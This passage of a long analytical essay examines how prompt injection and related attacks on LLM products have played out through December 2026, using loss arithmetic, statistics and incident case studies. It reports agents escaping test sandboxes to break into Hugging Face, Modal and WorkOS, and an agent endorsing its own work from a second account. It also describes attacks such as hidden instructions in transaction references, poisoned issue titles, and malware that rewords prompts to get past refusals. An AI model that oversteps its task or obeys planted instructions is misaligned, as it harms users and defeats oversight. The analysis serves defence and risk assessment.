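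Fiu's record has its own problems. The model had explicit instructions about the attack it was facing, and after about 500 emails it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. It also started skipping emails because they looked like attacks, which would make it unusable as a business assistant. Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Most senders made only one attempt, and Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who could exchange 20 messages with the agent would be more dangerous. He credits the result largely to the model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was Anthropic's most capable at the time.

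Better models probably do make attacks harder, and Willison has noticed this in his own use. He still advises against any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. OpenAI, like David C, considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. It hopes to make attacks steadily more difficult and expensive.

HouYi and similar attacks worked on most of the products researchers tried in 2023, yet the damage was small then too. Better defences may help explain why 2026 has not been worse, but they can't explain the early years, when defences were weak. The first three explanations have to account for that period.

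### The same weakness with and without a payment tool

The difference that permissions make is easiest to see with a formula:

Expected loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Popular Science's *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack* describes a hypothetical case that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave in 2023. A bank offers an assistant that answers questions about a customer's account. An attacker sends the customer a transaction request with instructions hidden in the reference. When the customer asks whether they are spending more this month, the model reads the transactions, follows the hidden instructions, and sends the customer's money to the attacker.

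Suppose the bank runs two versions. The first can only answer questions, so a successful injection produces a wrong or silly answer, which costs $5 of staff time to sort out. The second can also send money, and a successful injection costs $2,000. Each faces 10,000 attempts. The dollar figures and number of attempts are invented, and the success rates come from Trajectory Labs' test, which did not involve a bank.

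| Success rate in the test | Successes | Loss, answers only | Loss, can send money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.09% (recent Claude models without auto mode) | 9 | $45 | $18,000 |
| 5.83% (GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review) | 583 | $2,915 | $1,166,000 |
| 19.03% (GPT-5.6 Sol with full access) | 1,903 | $9,515 | $3,806,000 |

The payment tool multiplies the loss by 400 in every row of the table. Losses from the payment agent with the lowest attack success rate are nearly twice those from the answer-only chatbot with the highest. A bank that used the weakest model for its chatbot and then added payments would have to cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to below 0.05% to keep its losses from rising.

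The number of attempts would change too. Hijacking the chatbot earns an attacker nothing, but each attempt on the paying agent is worth $1.80 on average at the lowest success rate and about $117 at the middle one. If phishing brings in $5 for the same effort, a thief would stay with phishing at the lowest rate and switch to injection at the middle one. If the agent could send up to $20,000, an attempt at the lowest rate would be worth $18, and the thief would switch even though the defences were just as good as before. Growing permissions therefore undermine the second explanation as well as the first.

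Human approval does little to offset this. If customers refused 13.6% of fraudulent payments, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the $18,000 loss would fall to about $15,600. If they refused 5%, the rate seen late in long sessions, it would fall to $17,100. Customers might well be more careful with their own money than the testers were with someone else's code. But an agent that can do more also asks for more approvals, and some users will turn the requests off. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

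A limit in the payment software would be far more effective. If the bank capped each of these payments at $100, the total would fall from $18,000 to $900, regardless of what the model wrote or whether the customer was paying attention. David C advises developers setting such limits to assume that a successful injection can do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools.

Better defences are the only one of the four explanations that does not automatically weaken as permissions grow, but they have to keep improving to offset the greater harm from each failure. They also have to protect against attacks from more sources. OpenAI points out that a browser agent may encounter planted instructions in emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and any web page. Agents also sometimes try to use more access than a task needs. When someone at Anthropic asked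 Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, it tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

An operator can also limit the damage deliberately by restricting the model's privileges. David C reports a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes text from some party should have only that party's privileges. A bank's assistant, for example, would lose its ability to send money as soon as it read a stranger's transaction reference. It could still tell the customer how much they had spent, but the customer would have to make the next payment without it.

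## What a run of small incidents says about a large one

A year without losses is stronger evidence that a bank's payment assistant is safe if the assistant faced many attacks of different kinds during that year. Even a long record of failed attacks is little help in predicting how large the first loss will be.

### The rule of three

Suppose every attack on a product succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened to earlier attacks. Then n attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, 100 attacks would all fail about 37% of the time, so 100 failures don't rule out a success rate of 1%.

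To set an upper limit, statisticians look for the value of p at which an unbroken run of failures would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, and 3/n is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. They took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

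In the public test of the email assistant Fiu, all 6,000 attempts to obtain its secret failed. By the rule of three, the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to 3/6,000, or 0.05%. For the 720 failed attacks on Claude models in auto mode, the upper limit is 3/720, or 0.42%.

The rule ignores anything known before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends including that knowledge through a prior, a probability distribution for the success rate chosen before seeing the results. Suppose similar products had a success rate of about 1%, and an analyst gives that as much weight as 100 attempts. After 72 failed attacks, the analyst's average estimate would be 0.58%. Someone who started by treating every rate as equally likely would get 1.35%. After 6,000 failures the two estimates would be almost identical, so the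 prior matters mainly in small tests.

Multiplying upper limits also gives too pessimistic a result. Suppose an attack has to get past two independent safeguards, each of which has stopped all 300 attacks recorded against it. The rule of three gives each safeguard a 95% upper limit of 1% on its failure rate. Multiplying the two limits gives 0.01%, which is higher than a 95% limit on the combined rate should be. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises this problem with the rule.

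### Repeated attacks are not all new evidence

The 720 attempts came from 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If a model responds to a scenario in much the same way every time, the nine repeats add little. Survey statisticians handle this by calculating an effective number of trials:

effective trials = total trials / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. The upper limit rises from 0.42% if r is 0, when all 720 attempts count as independent trials, to 4.2% if r is 1, when only 72 do. If r is 0.25, there are about 222 effective trials and the limit is 1.4%. The test provides no way to estimate r, because every attempt had the same outcome.

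Some evidence comes from a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured how often this small open model followed an instruction planted in a text it had to summarise. Across 174 prompts, each run twice, the paper found that repeated attempts were close to independent. It estimated that an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts 99.6% of the time, but only 93.6% of the time by resending one prompt. Resending therefore raised the estimated chance of ten straight failures from 0.4% to 6.4%.

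Repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 were further from independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. They were lower probably because some targets were fairly easy to attack and others almost never gave way. This is good for the defender of a resistant target, but the hundredth failed attack on that target is hardly evidence about any other.

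Differently worded attacks can be repeats too. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a comparison of two automated attack tools, which found 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks on a small model. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried three attacks not used in the training. At worst, those attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the model trained on the smaller one in 11. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks. The test was small, and they had chosen tasks already known to be weak spots, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups.

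The effective number of attempts on Fiu is likewise smaller than 6,000. According to Willison, the attempts came from about 2,000 people, and counting each person once raises the limit to 0.15%. Irarrázaval recounts that Fiu began treating the emails as a possible security exercise around email 500, so the first 500 are the closest to ordinary use. Using only those raises the limit to 0.6%, twelve times the original figure.

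### Attackers who adapt

A failed attack can help the attacker write a better one, so p, the probability that an attack succeeds, may rise during the test. A surgical complication, by contrast, does not become more likely because a surgeon has avoided it so far.

The researchers who compared the two attack tools also built PIPETTE, a system that trains agents against a wider range of attack techniques. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than half a percent of the time on average on a public set of everyday tasks. Attackers that rewrote their instructions over about 250 tries still succeeded at up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The two figures are from different sets of tasks, so the gap between them exaggerates how much adapting helps an attacker.

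Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker adjusted the request. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% in conversations, and against Claude Opus 4.6 from 3.6% to 16.2%. The rate fell for three of Amazon's models. Cisco's categories included hate speech, so at least part of the test was closer to jailbreaking than to hiding instructions in an email.

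An attacker can also move to another part of the product. VentureBeat reported that 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment, which gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the success rate. But when the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had broken through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Fiu also ran on this model, but the 6,000 failed attacks on it are evidence about emails sent to an assistant with Fiu's tools and instructions, not about a browser agent.

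Newer models have better scores, but the same problem remains. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against browser agents running Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 2.3%. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks with new kinds of attack, reports a success rate of 10.0% against the same model, plus or minus 4.2 points. PromptArmor sells security services and designed the benchmark to find attacks that work on leading models. Even so, the two results are compatible, because the 129 browser scenarios were not a random sample of the attacks Opus 5 might face.

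Finally, the rule assumes that someone would have noticed a success. Before July 2026, Anthropic might have counted no break-ins to outside systems across its 141,006 evaluation runs, which would have given an upper limit of 0.0021%. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company searched its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and found three incidents. That raises the 95% upper limit to about 0.0055%, assuming one run per incident. Many of the runs probably could not reach the internet, so the rate among those that could would be higher. If nobody has searched a product's records, a count of zero can't be used to set an upper limit.

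### When a few losses outweigh the rest

A success rate gives no information about the size of each loss. If most losses were close to the average, a few hundred small incidents would be a good guide to the next one. Losses from security failures tend to be much more uneven, with many small ones and a few that exceed all the others combined. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. A simple version is:

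P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

P(X > x) is the share of incidents whose losses exceed x, and m is the smallest loss counted. The exponent a determines how quickly large losses become rare, and a smaller a means a heavier tail.

If m = $10,000 and a = 0.8, both invented for illustration, half of all incidents cost less than about $24,000. The share above $100 million is (10,000/100,000,000)^0.8, or 0.063%, which is about one incident in 1,600. The chance that 500 incidents include none that large is (1 − 0.00063)^500, or about 73%. An industry could therefore have 500 incidents without a $100 million loss, despite being exposed to one throughout. With 5,000 incidents, the chance of none that large falls to about 4%.

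The result depends heavily on a:

| Exponent a | Expected losses above $1 million in 500 incidents | Incidents per loss above $100 million | Chance of no loss above $100 million in 500 incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 32 | 250 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 13 | 1,600 | 73% |
| 1.2 | 2 | 63,000 | 99% |

The absence of a $100 million loss barely distinguishes the second row from the third. The number of losses above $1 million distinguishes them much better, so it is more useful to count medium-sized incidents. But this only works if the record is reasonably complete, and companies can settle many losses of that size without telling anyone.

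When a is 1 or less, the formula also has no finite average. Real losses have some ceiling, but the average of past losses can still jump each time a loss sets a new record. An insurer that set its price from the first 500 incidents could be badly wrong even if its arithmetic was correct.

The sizes of data breaches have a heavy tail. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), Maillart and Sornette studied how many people's personal details were lost in each breach and estimated a power-law exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1, which means that breaches ten times as large are about a fifth as common. The exponent was about the same for different types and sizes of organisation. In *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest analysed a decade of US breaches and found that a lognormal distribution fitted the sizes well. A lognormal also has a long tail, but it makes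 very large breaches rarer than a power law does. They found no increase in the typical size or frequency of breaches over the decade, although a few enormous ones had given the opposite impression.

Neither study measured LLM incidents, and both counted people's records, which don't convert neatly into dollars. A $100 million loss at a single company also wouldn't be a major disruption as defined here, since that requires harm to many organisations at once. Harm on that scale depends mainly on how many customers rely on the same product or provider, and a list of past losses at individual companies doesn't include that information.

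### How people read a near miss

The statistics suggest treating a short run of good outcomes with caution. In experiments, people tend to do the opposite.

For *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to evaluate the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants judged the manager by the outcome, rating the lucky one about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed.

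In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a rover on Mars through a likely storm or wait. All of them received the same odds of damage, but those who also learned that a rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive more often. Knowing this made the danger feel smaller to them.

Outside an experiment, people aren't told the odds, so surviving a storm is some evidence, though not much, that storms are survivable. After three storms without damage, the exact calculation that the rule of three approximates still allows a failure rate as high as 63% per storm.

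A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they understand it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin tested this in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), using decisions about hurricane evacuation, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a past event as a disaster that had not happened took more risks. When the description made clear that disaster had almost happened, people took more precautions.

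EchoLeak, the flaw that exposed data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, fits both descriptions. A manager could hear, accurately, that Microsoft had fixed the flaw and knew of no stolen customer data, or that an attacker could have stolen confidential documents by sending an email that no one had to click. If the experimental results apply here, a manager who hears the first account will be more willing to connect the next assistant to the company's files. The results may not fully apply, since the participants were making hypothetical decisions and had no customers or security team to answer to.

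### The Challenger launch decisions

An organisation can repeat a mistake for several years while keeping proper records of every step. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied such a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the process the "normalization of deviance".

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The original design did not allow for any gas damage to the seals, but engineers found some after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They investigated, concluded that the seal had a margin of safety and a second seal behind it, and accepted the risk. When damage appeared again, they compared it with what they had already accepted, so the amount they considered acceptable grew as the flights continued.

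On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the forecast cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's management withdrew the advice.

Vaughan found that managers mostly followed the rules for deciding whether a risk was acceptable, rather than knowingly breaking rules to keep to a schedule. Each decision became a precedent for the next. The people doing the work saw it as ordinary engineering, though it looked like deviance to outsiders after the accident.

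Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The 24 earlier flights, all without the loss of a shuttle, put an upper limit of about 12% on the chance of loss per flight. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that NASA's management put the chance at about one in 100,000. The flight record could not have supported that figure. The cold also made Challenger's last launch different from the earlier ones, so the flights were not identical trials, and neither are attacks on two different AI products.

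### Rehberger's argument about LLM products

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), Johann Rehberger, who had demonstrated the theft of email through ChatGPT plugins, applies Vaughan's idea to companies that build and use LLM products. His argument, as Willison (2025) quotes it, has four premises:

1. A model's output is unreliable. The model will not consistently follow its instructions, especially if an attacker can influence what it reads.
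2. Companies increasingly allow this output to trigger consequential actions.
3. Most of the time, nothing goes wrong.
4. Vendors and their customers gradually lower their guard or skip human checks because "it worked last time".

He concludes that organisations mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security. The danger grows because each month without one makes it easier to justify giving the product another permission.

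Good evidence supports the first premise, although the error rate has fallen. The second is a matter of product design. OpenAI acknowledges that a successful attack could hypothetically make its browser agent forward sensitive email, send money, or delete files. The third is probably true as well, though there may be incidents nobody has detected.

The fourth is harder to establish because it concerns why people relaxed their checks. Testers of Claude Code refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which fits Rehberger's description, but fatigue could also explain it. Luu (2015) argues in *Normalization of deviance* that software companies commonly come to accept bad practices, and supports this with stories from his own career. The stories make the process believable but don't show how common it is. Companies also sometimes respond to warnings, as when Anthropic searched its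 own records because of an incident at OpenAI.

The main objection to Rehberger is that tolerating a known flaw can be reasonable. People drive cars and open email attachments even though both are sometimes dangerous. If an assistant saves a company $200,000 a year in staff time and successful attacks cost it $18,000, the company should probably keep the assistant, even if nobody ever fixes prompt injection. The vendors are also open about the flaw. OpenAI expects to work on it for years, and Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate for attacks on its browser agent "still represents meaningful risk".

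This is a strong objection to any claim that using a flawed product is deviance. It is weaker against Rehberger's point about evidence, because being open about a risk doesn't show that accepting it is reasonable rather than normalised. The shuttle engineers had also documented their flaw and formally accepted it. Whether the trade is reasonable depends on how the company arrived at the $18,000. If the figure is an average from years without a major incident, and rare losses can be very large, it leaves out the loss that matters most. If part of the loss falls on customers whose data the assistant can read, the company is also accepting a risk on behalf of people who get little of the saving.

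A company can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make it withdraw a permission. For example, it might switch off payments after the first unauthorised transfer, however small. Without such a rule, it will compare the first small theft with all the months without one, and probably decide that the system mostly works. Willison has forecast a disaster from this kind of drift. In his comments on the essay, he asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm.

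### Heinrich's ratio

Rehberger worries that a lack of serious incidents makes people careless. An older idea from industrial safety is that small accidents predict large ones. H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that among 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw this as a pyramid and infer that preventing accidents at the base will reduce serious injuries in proportion.

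Heinrich had thin evidence for his ratio, which, applied to LLM products, would predict one serious incident for every 329 harmless or minor ones. Fred Manuele, a safety specialist, pointed out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that Heinrich's original records are not available, so nobody can check how he arrived at the numbers. Manuele also argued that many serious injuries have different causes from frequent minor ones, so preventing the minor ones may not prevent the serious ones.

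An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, even though the company's personal injury rate had been improving. A panel chaired by James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken this improvement for evidence that its refineries were under control. The number of workers who slip and fall is weak evidence of whether a tower is overfilling with flammable liquid. An operator of an LLM product could make a similar mistake by judging the product's security by how often its chatbot swears. Better training might halve that number while the server behind the chatbot still ran any code the model wrote.

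Khodayari and colleagues counted 15,387 prompts planted on the web, which are a good test of the pyramid. Only 13 were meant to steal data, so the prompts appear to form a very wide base with a tiny top. But many seem to have come from site owners keeping crawlers away, and if twice as many site owners did this next year, there would be no reason to expect twice as many attempts to steal data.

Hindsight makes the pyramid look more reliable than it is. After a serious accident, investigators search for earlier warnings and usually find some. They rarely search as hard at similar sites where nothing happened, which may have had just as many warnings. To test whether small incidents predict large ones, a researcher would have to count earlier incidents in the same way for products that later suffered a large loss and products that did not. There have been too few large losses from LLM products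 to make that comparison.

Small incidents are more informative about a large one when both have the same cause. An email that gets one assistant to reveal a salary and one that gets thousands of assistants to forward it to others both depend on models following planted instructions. More salary leaks of this kind would be a reason to worry about a mass-forwarded email. The size of that larger incident would still depend on how many assistants can send email without approval, not on how many small incidents came before it.

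## Whether early incidents foreshadowed later damage

There have been too few large losses for a statistical test, but one can still check each larger event for an earlier, smaller incident with the same cause. The table makes this comparison for six events from 2025 and 2026. Some happened to companies that don't sell LLM products, but each involved a chatbot, coding assistant or agent.

| Event | Mechanism | Harm | Earliest similar incident in an LLM product | Years between |
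| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Q coding extension, July 2025 | Credential theft: an outsider used an access token to add code to a release | Malicious code reached users but could not run | ChatGPT passwords for sale, 2023 (loose match) | 2 |
| Salesloft Drift chatbot, August 2025 | Credential theft: an intruder took tokens for customers' accounts | Data copied from hundreds of organisations | ChatGPT passwords for sale, 2023 | 2 |
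| Nx programming tools, August 2025 | Credential theft: commands hidden in a title exposed a publishing token | Over 1,700 users' secrets and 6,700 private code collections made public | MathGPT's exposed key, early 2023 (loose match) | 2.5 |
| Cline coding agent, early 2026 | Prompt injection, then credential theft | One unauthorised release, with a mild payload | MathGPT's exposed key, early 2023 | 3 |
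| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents exceeded their task, with no outside attacker | Access to internal systems, datasets and credentials | None found for the agents' behaviour | – |
| WorkOS, October 2026 | An agent exceeded its task, with no intended attack | Customer records copied from a sales tool | AI Dungeon's exposed stories, April 2021 (for the open interface only) | 5.5 |

### Three cases of stolen credentials

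Amazon Q is a coding assistant that programmers can add to their editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's build system held a token with too many permissions. An outsider used it to add code to the extension's public repository, and the next release included that code automatically. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) reports that the code was written to start Amazon Q with a prompt asking for commands to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources.

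A syntax error stopped the code from running. This was still a security incident for Amazon because an outsider had altered a live product, though it was only a near miss for customers. The outsider claimed to have received administrator rights after proposing a change from a new account, but CyberInsider reports that a researcher found no trace of that proposal in GitHub's logs. Amazon publicly acknowledged the altered release only after 404 Media had reported it.

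An intruder did far more damage through Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites, without having to trick it. The intruder got into Salesloft, the company behind Drift, and obtained the tokens that connected the chatbot to customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. Cloudflare was one of hundreds of organisations affected (Cloudflare, 2025). Between 12 and 17 August, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases, in which customers had sometimes pasted secrets. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in that text, saw no suspicious use of them, and replaced them all. Other customers lost much less. Elastic, for example, found that its Salesforce records were untouched and that a single email account had been exposed.

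The Nx attack began with a proposed change to the project's code. Strumpflohner (2025) explains in *S1ngularity* that the attacker put commands in its title, and an automated check ran them because it inserted the title directly into a script. This is the same mistake as SQL injection, and no model was involved. The commands gave the attacker control of the repository and, through it, the token for publishing Nx on npm. Malicious versions of Nx, which is installed about six million times a week, were available for four hours.

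Those versions collected passwords and keys from programmers' computers and published them on GitHub. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, this happened to over 1,700 users. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken the pages down. Someone then used leaked tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts, two thirds of them owned by organisations. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and most of them hadn't known they were affected.

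The attack became well known because the malware also prompted AI assistants on the victims' computers to search for sensitive files, but this mostly failed. About half of the victims had an assistant, and many of these assistants were badly configured. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and refusals increased when the attacker reworded the prompt to claim the search was an authorised security test. Overall, the AI search extracted data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets among the 20,000 files taken this way, compared with over 2,000 leaked in the whole attack.

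Earlier attacks on GitHub's automation gave a better warning of the Nx attack than chatbot incidents did. Wiz names two, on the software projects Ultralytics and tj-actions, and says they "felt a bit like near misses". The closest precedent for the Nx attack's AI search was the altered Amazon Q extension, about a month earlier. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* discusses the Nx and Amazon cases together with LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in the same month as the Amazon case.

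Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package* estimates that Claude Code generated a contribution to Nx on 21 August, five days before the attack. If that contribution introduced the faulty check, Nx has one more link to the early record, as a case of insecure generated code that looked finished. However, an estimate of who or what wrote some code is weak evidence.

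### Cline and the Instagram accounts

The developers of Cline, a coding agent, used another agent, Claude Code, to sort incoming bug reports. Willison's collection *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (2026) describes how the researcher Adnan Khan found a way to attack this setup. Anyone could file a report, and the software put the report's title into Claude Code's prompt. Because Claude Code could run commands, instructions planted in a title could make it install an attacker's program.

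The sorting job had no access to the keys for publishing Cline, but it shared a cache with the job that built the nightly release, which did. An attacker could leave a program in the cache for the nightly job to load. Khan reported this privately, but Cline didn't act promptly, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version. It installed OpenClaw on users' computers and did nothing worse.

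MathGPT had failed in much the same way three years earlier. In both cases, a stranger's text led a model to run code on a machine that gave the stranger access to a secret key. Cline's key was far more valuable, because it let the attacker send any program to everyone who installed the new version, whereas MathGPT's could be used to exhaust one app's budget. Of the six events, Cline is the best evidence that an early incident foreshadowed later damage, but Khan's report gave its developers a much more useful warning because it identified the exact flaw in their product.

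A case from June 2026 is even closer to the early chatbot stories. Meta had enabled its AI support assistant to guide users through account recovery. According to Willison, hackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking the assistant to link new email addresses to them. The trick behind the one-dollar car was at least as sophisticated, but the dealer's chatbot could not hand over the car. Although Willison thinks the Instagram trick hardly counts as prompt injection, it fits the expectation that losses grow when operators give a product more power.

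### Agents with no attacker behind them

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one unreleased, could exploit software flaws, with their safeguards deliberately loosened. Express Computer's *When the sandbox breaks* describes how the agents broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI said that the agents were looking for the answers to the test and that nobody had told them to attack anyone. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement before it knew where the agents came from.

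Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into four accounts at four services run by other companies. One belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud platform, who had left open an interface that let anyone on the internet run code. The agents used it as a base for the larger attack. A security executive quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's AI agents compromised a customer at second tech firm Modal* asked how OpenAI could have failed to isolate the agents properly.

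The WorkOS case has a similar explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker. WorkOS, which provides infrastructure for software developers, noticed on 30 October that someone was copying customer records in bulk from an internal sales tool. A security researcher then came forward and said that an agent had escaped from a test. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) reports that WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched the researcher's records with the company's logs, which confirms whose agent it was. Only the researcher has said that the intrusion was unintended, and nobody has publicly explained how the agent escaped.

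WorkOS's security failings were familiar ones. The tool was reachable from the internet, accepted a predictable credential meant for developers, and had no request rate limit. The agent first got in on 25 October, five days before anyone noticed. A similar lack of limits and alarms had exposed AI Dungeon players' stories in 2021. An ordinary thief could have used the same gaps at WorkOS, so we can learn about the security weaknesses from the resemblance, but little about the attacker.

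I haven't found an incident from 2020 to 2023 in which an LLM product broke into another organisation's systems without an attacker directing it. Products of that period could hardly have done so. The useful warnings came much later, from the same laboratories. Express Computer reports that the unreleased OpenAI model had escaped from internal test environments in earlier safety tests, without attacking anyone outside. These near misses gave OpenAI a warning before the July break-in.

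Similar cases soon followed. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 evaluation attempts. In the worst, an agent tried and failed to get malicious code into a public software project, and used a second account to endorse its own work. The institute had given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything, as OpenAI's agents had. The agents in the CERT-In and Medicare cases also went beyond their tasks.

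People have also used such agents for deliberate attacks. The WorkOS agent ran on ARTEX, a free tool that plans and carries out break-ins for authorised security tests. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that a group linked to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with confirmed activity inside nine of them. In these attacks the LLM worked as the attacker intended, so a chatbot leak in 2023 did not foreshadow them.

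### Which events were major disruptions

Drift and Nx come closest to the definition of a major disruption. Both affected hundreds of organisations at once, and the Nx attack also spread from individual programmers to their employers. These accounts contain no public evidence of widespread service interruptions, and nobody has given a reliable total for the financial losses. Whether the two incidents qualify therefore depends on whether stolen data counts as a large loss, and I think private code and working passwords from hundreds of organisations should.

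The other four don't qualify on the public record. Amazon's malicious code never ran, and the attacker in the Cline case did little despite being in a position to do much more. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious, but OpenAI says it identified nothing else of comparable scale or severity. WorkOS has at least 3,000 customers and has not said how many the leak affected. The data known to have leaked is mainly contact details, account histories and support discussions.

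The two largest events both involved stolen credentials, and neither attacker got in by manipulating a model. Judging by these events, prompt injection had still not caused a major disruption by early December 2026.

### Warnings that led to nothing

It is fairer to start with the warnings than with the later events, because this guards against hindsight. By the end of 2024, at least 13 kinds of failure or demonstration had occurred that someone could reasonably have taken as a sign of worse to come.

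| Early warning | Larger event of the same kind by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Lee Luda repeats private messages, 2020–21 | None known |
| AI Dungeon exposes stories through an open interface, 2021 | WorkOS |
| Copilot suggests insecure code, 2021 | Possibly Nx |
| Users talk chatbots out of their instructions, 2022 | Instagram account takeovers |
| Products reveal their system prompts, 2022 | None known |
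| MathGPT runs generated code, 2023 | Cline |
| Planted text makes products leak data, 2023 | None confirmed |
| An email makes an assistant forward it, 2023 | None known |
| ChatGPT shows users each other's chat titles, 2023 | None known |
| Samsung's staff paste secrets into ChatGPT, 2023 | In part: the prompts copied from inference providers |
| Criminals sell ChatGPT passwords, 2023 | Drift, and loosely Amazon Q |
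| ChatGPT repeats its training text, 2023 | None known |
| Models invent software packages, 2024 | None with a known victim |

Seven of the 13 warnings have no known larger successor, four have one, and two are doubtful. The exact numbers mean little because rows could be merged or split. The seven without a successor include some of the most alarming, such as the self-forwarding email and the theft of data through planted text. The Hugging Face break-in, which attracted worldwide attention, matches none of the 13, so a security manager who had ranked future dangers by the early incidents would have missed it.

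The matches are also less impressive than they look, because stolen credentials and tampered packages are not problems specific to LLM products. Wiz's *Cloud Threats Retrospective 2026* attributes about 80% of documented cloud intrusions in 2025 to well-known weaknesses, including exposed secrets and misconfigurations. Some larger event was therefore likely to involve stolen credentials whether or not anyone had sold a ChatGPT password in 2023. The same is true of tampered packages. OpenAI had to update the security certificates for its Mac apps after attacks on two widely used programming tools, as it explained in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) and *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Cline and the Instagram takeovers are the clearest cases in which a weakness particular to LLM products was known early and did more harm later.

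### How long SQL injection took

The lack of known damage may only mean that it has not happened yet. SQL injection is the usual comparison. Jeff Forristal, writing as Rain Forest Puppy, described the technique in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in December 1998. According to US prosecutors, attackers used it in December 2007 to get into Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops and restaurants. Heartland disclosed the breach in January 2009, and that August prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez over the theft of more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and other companies.

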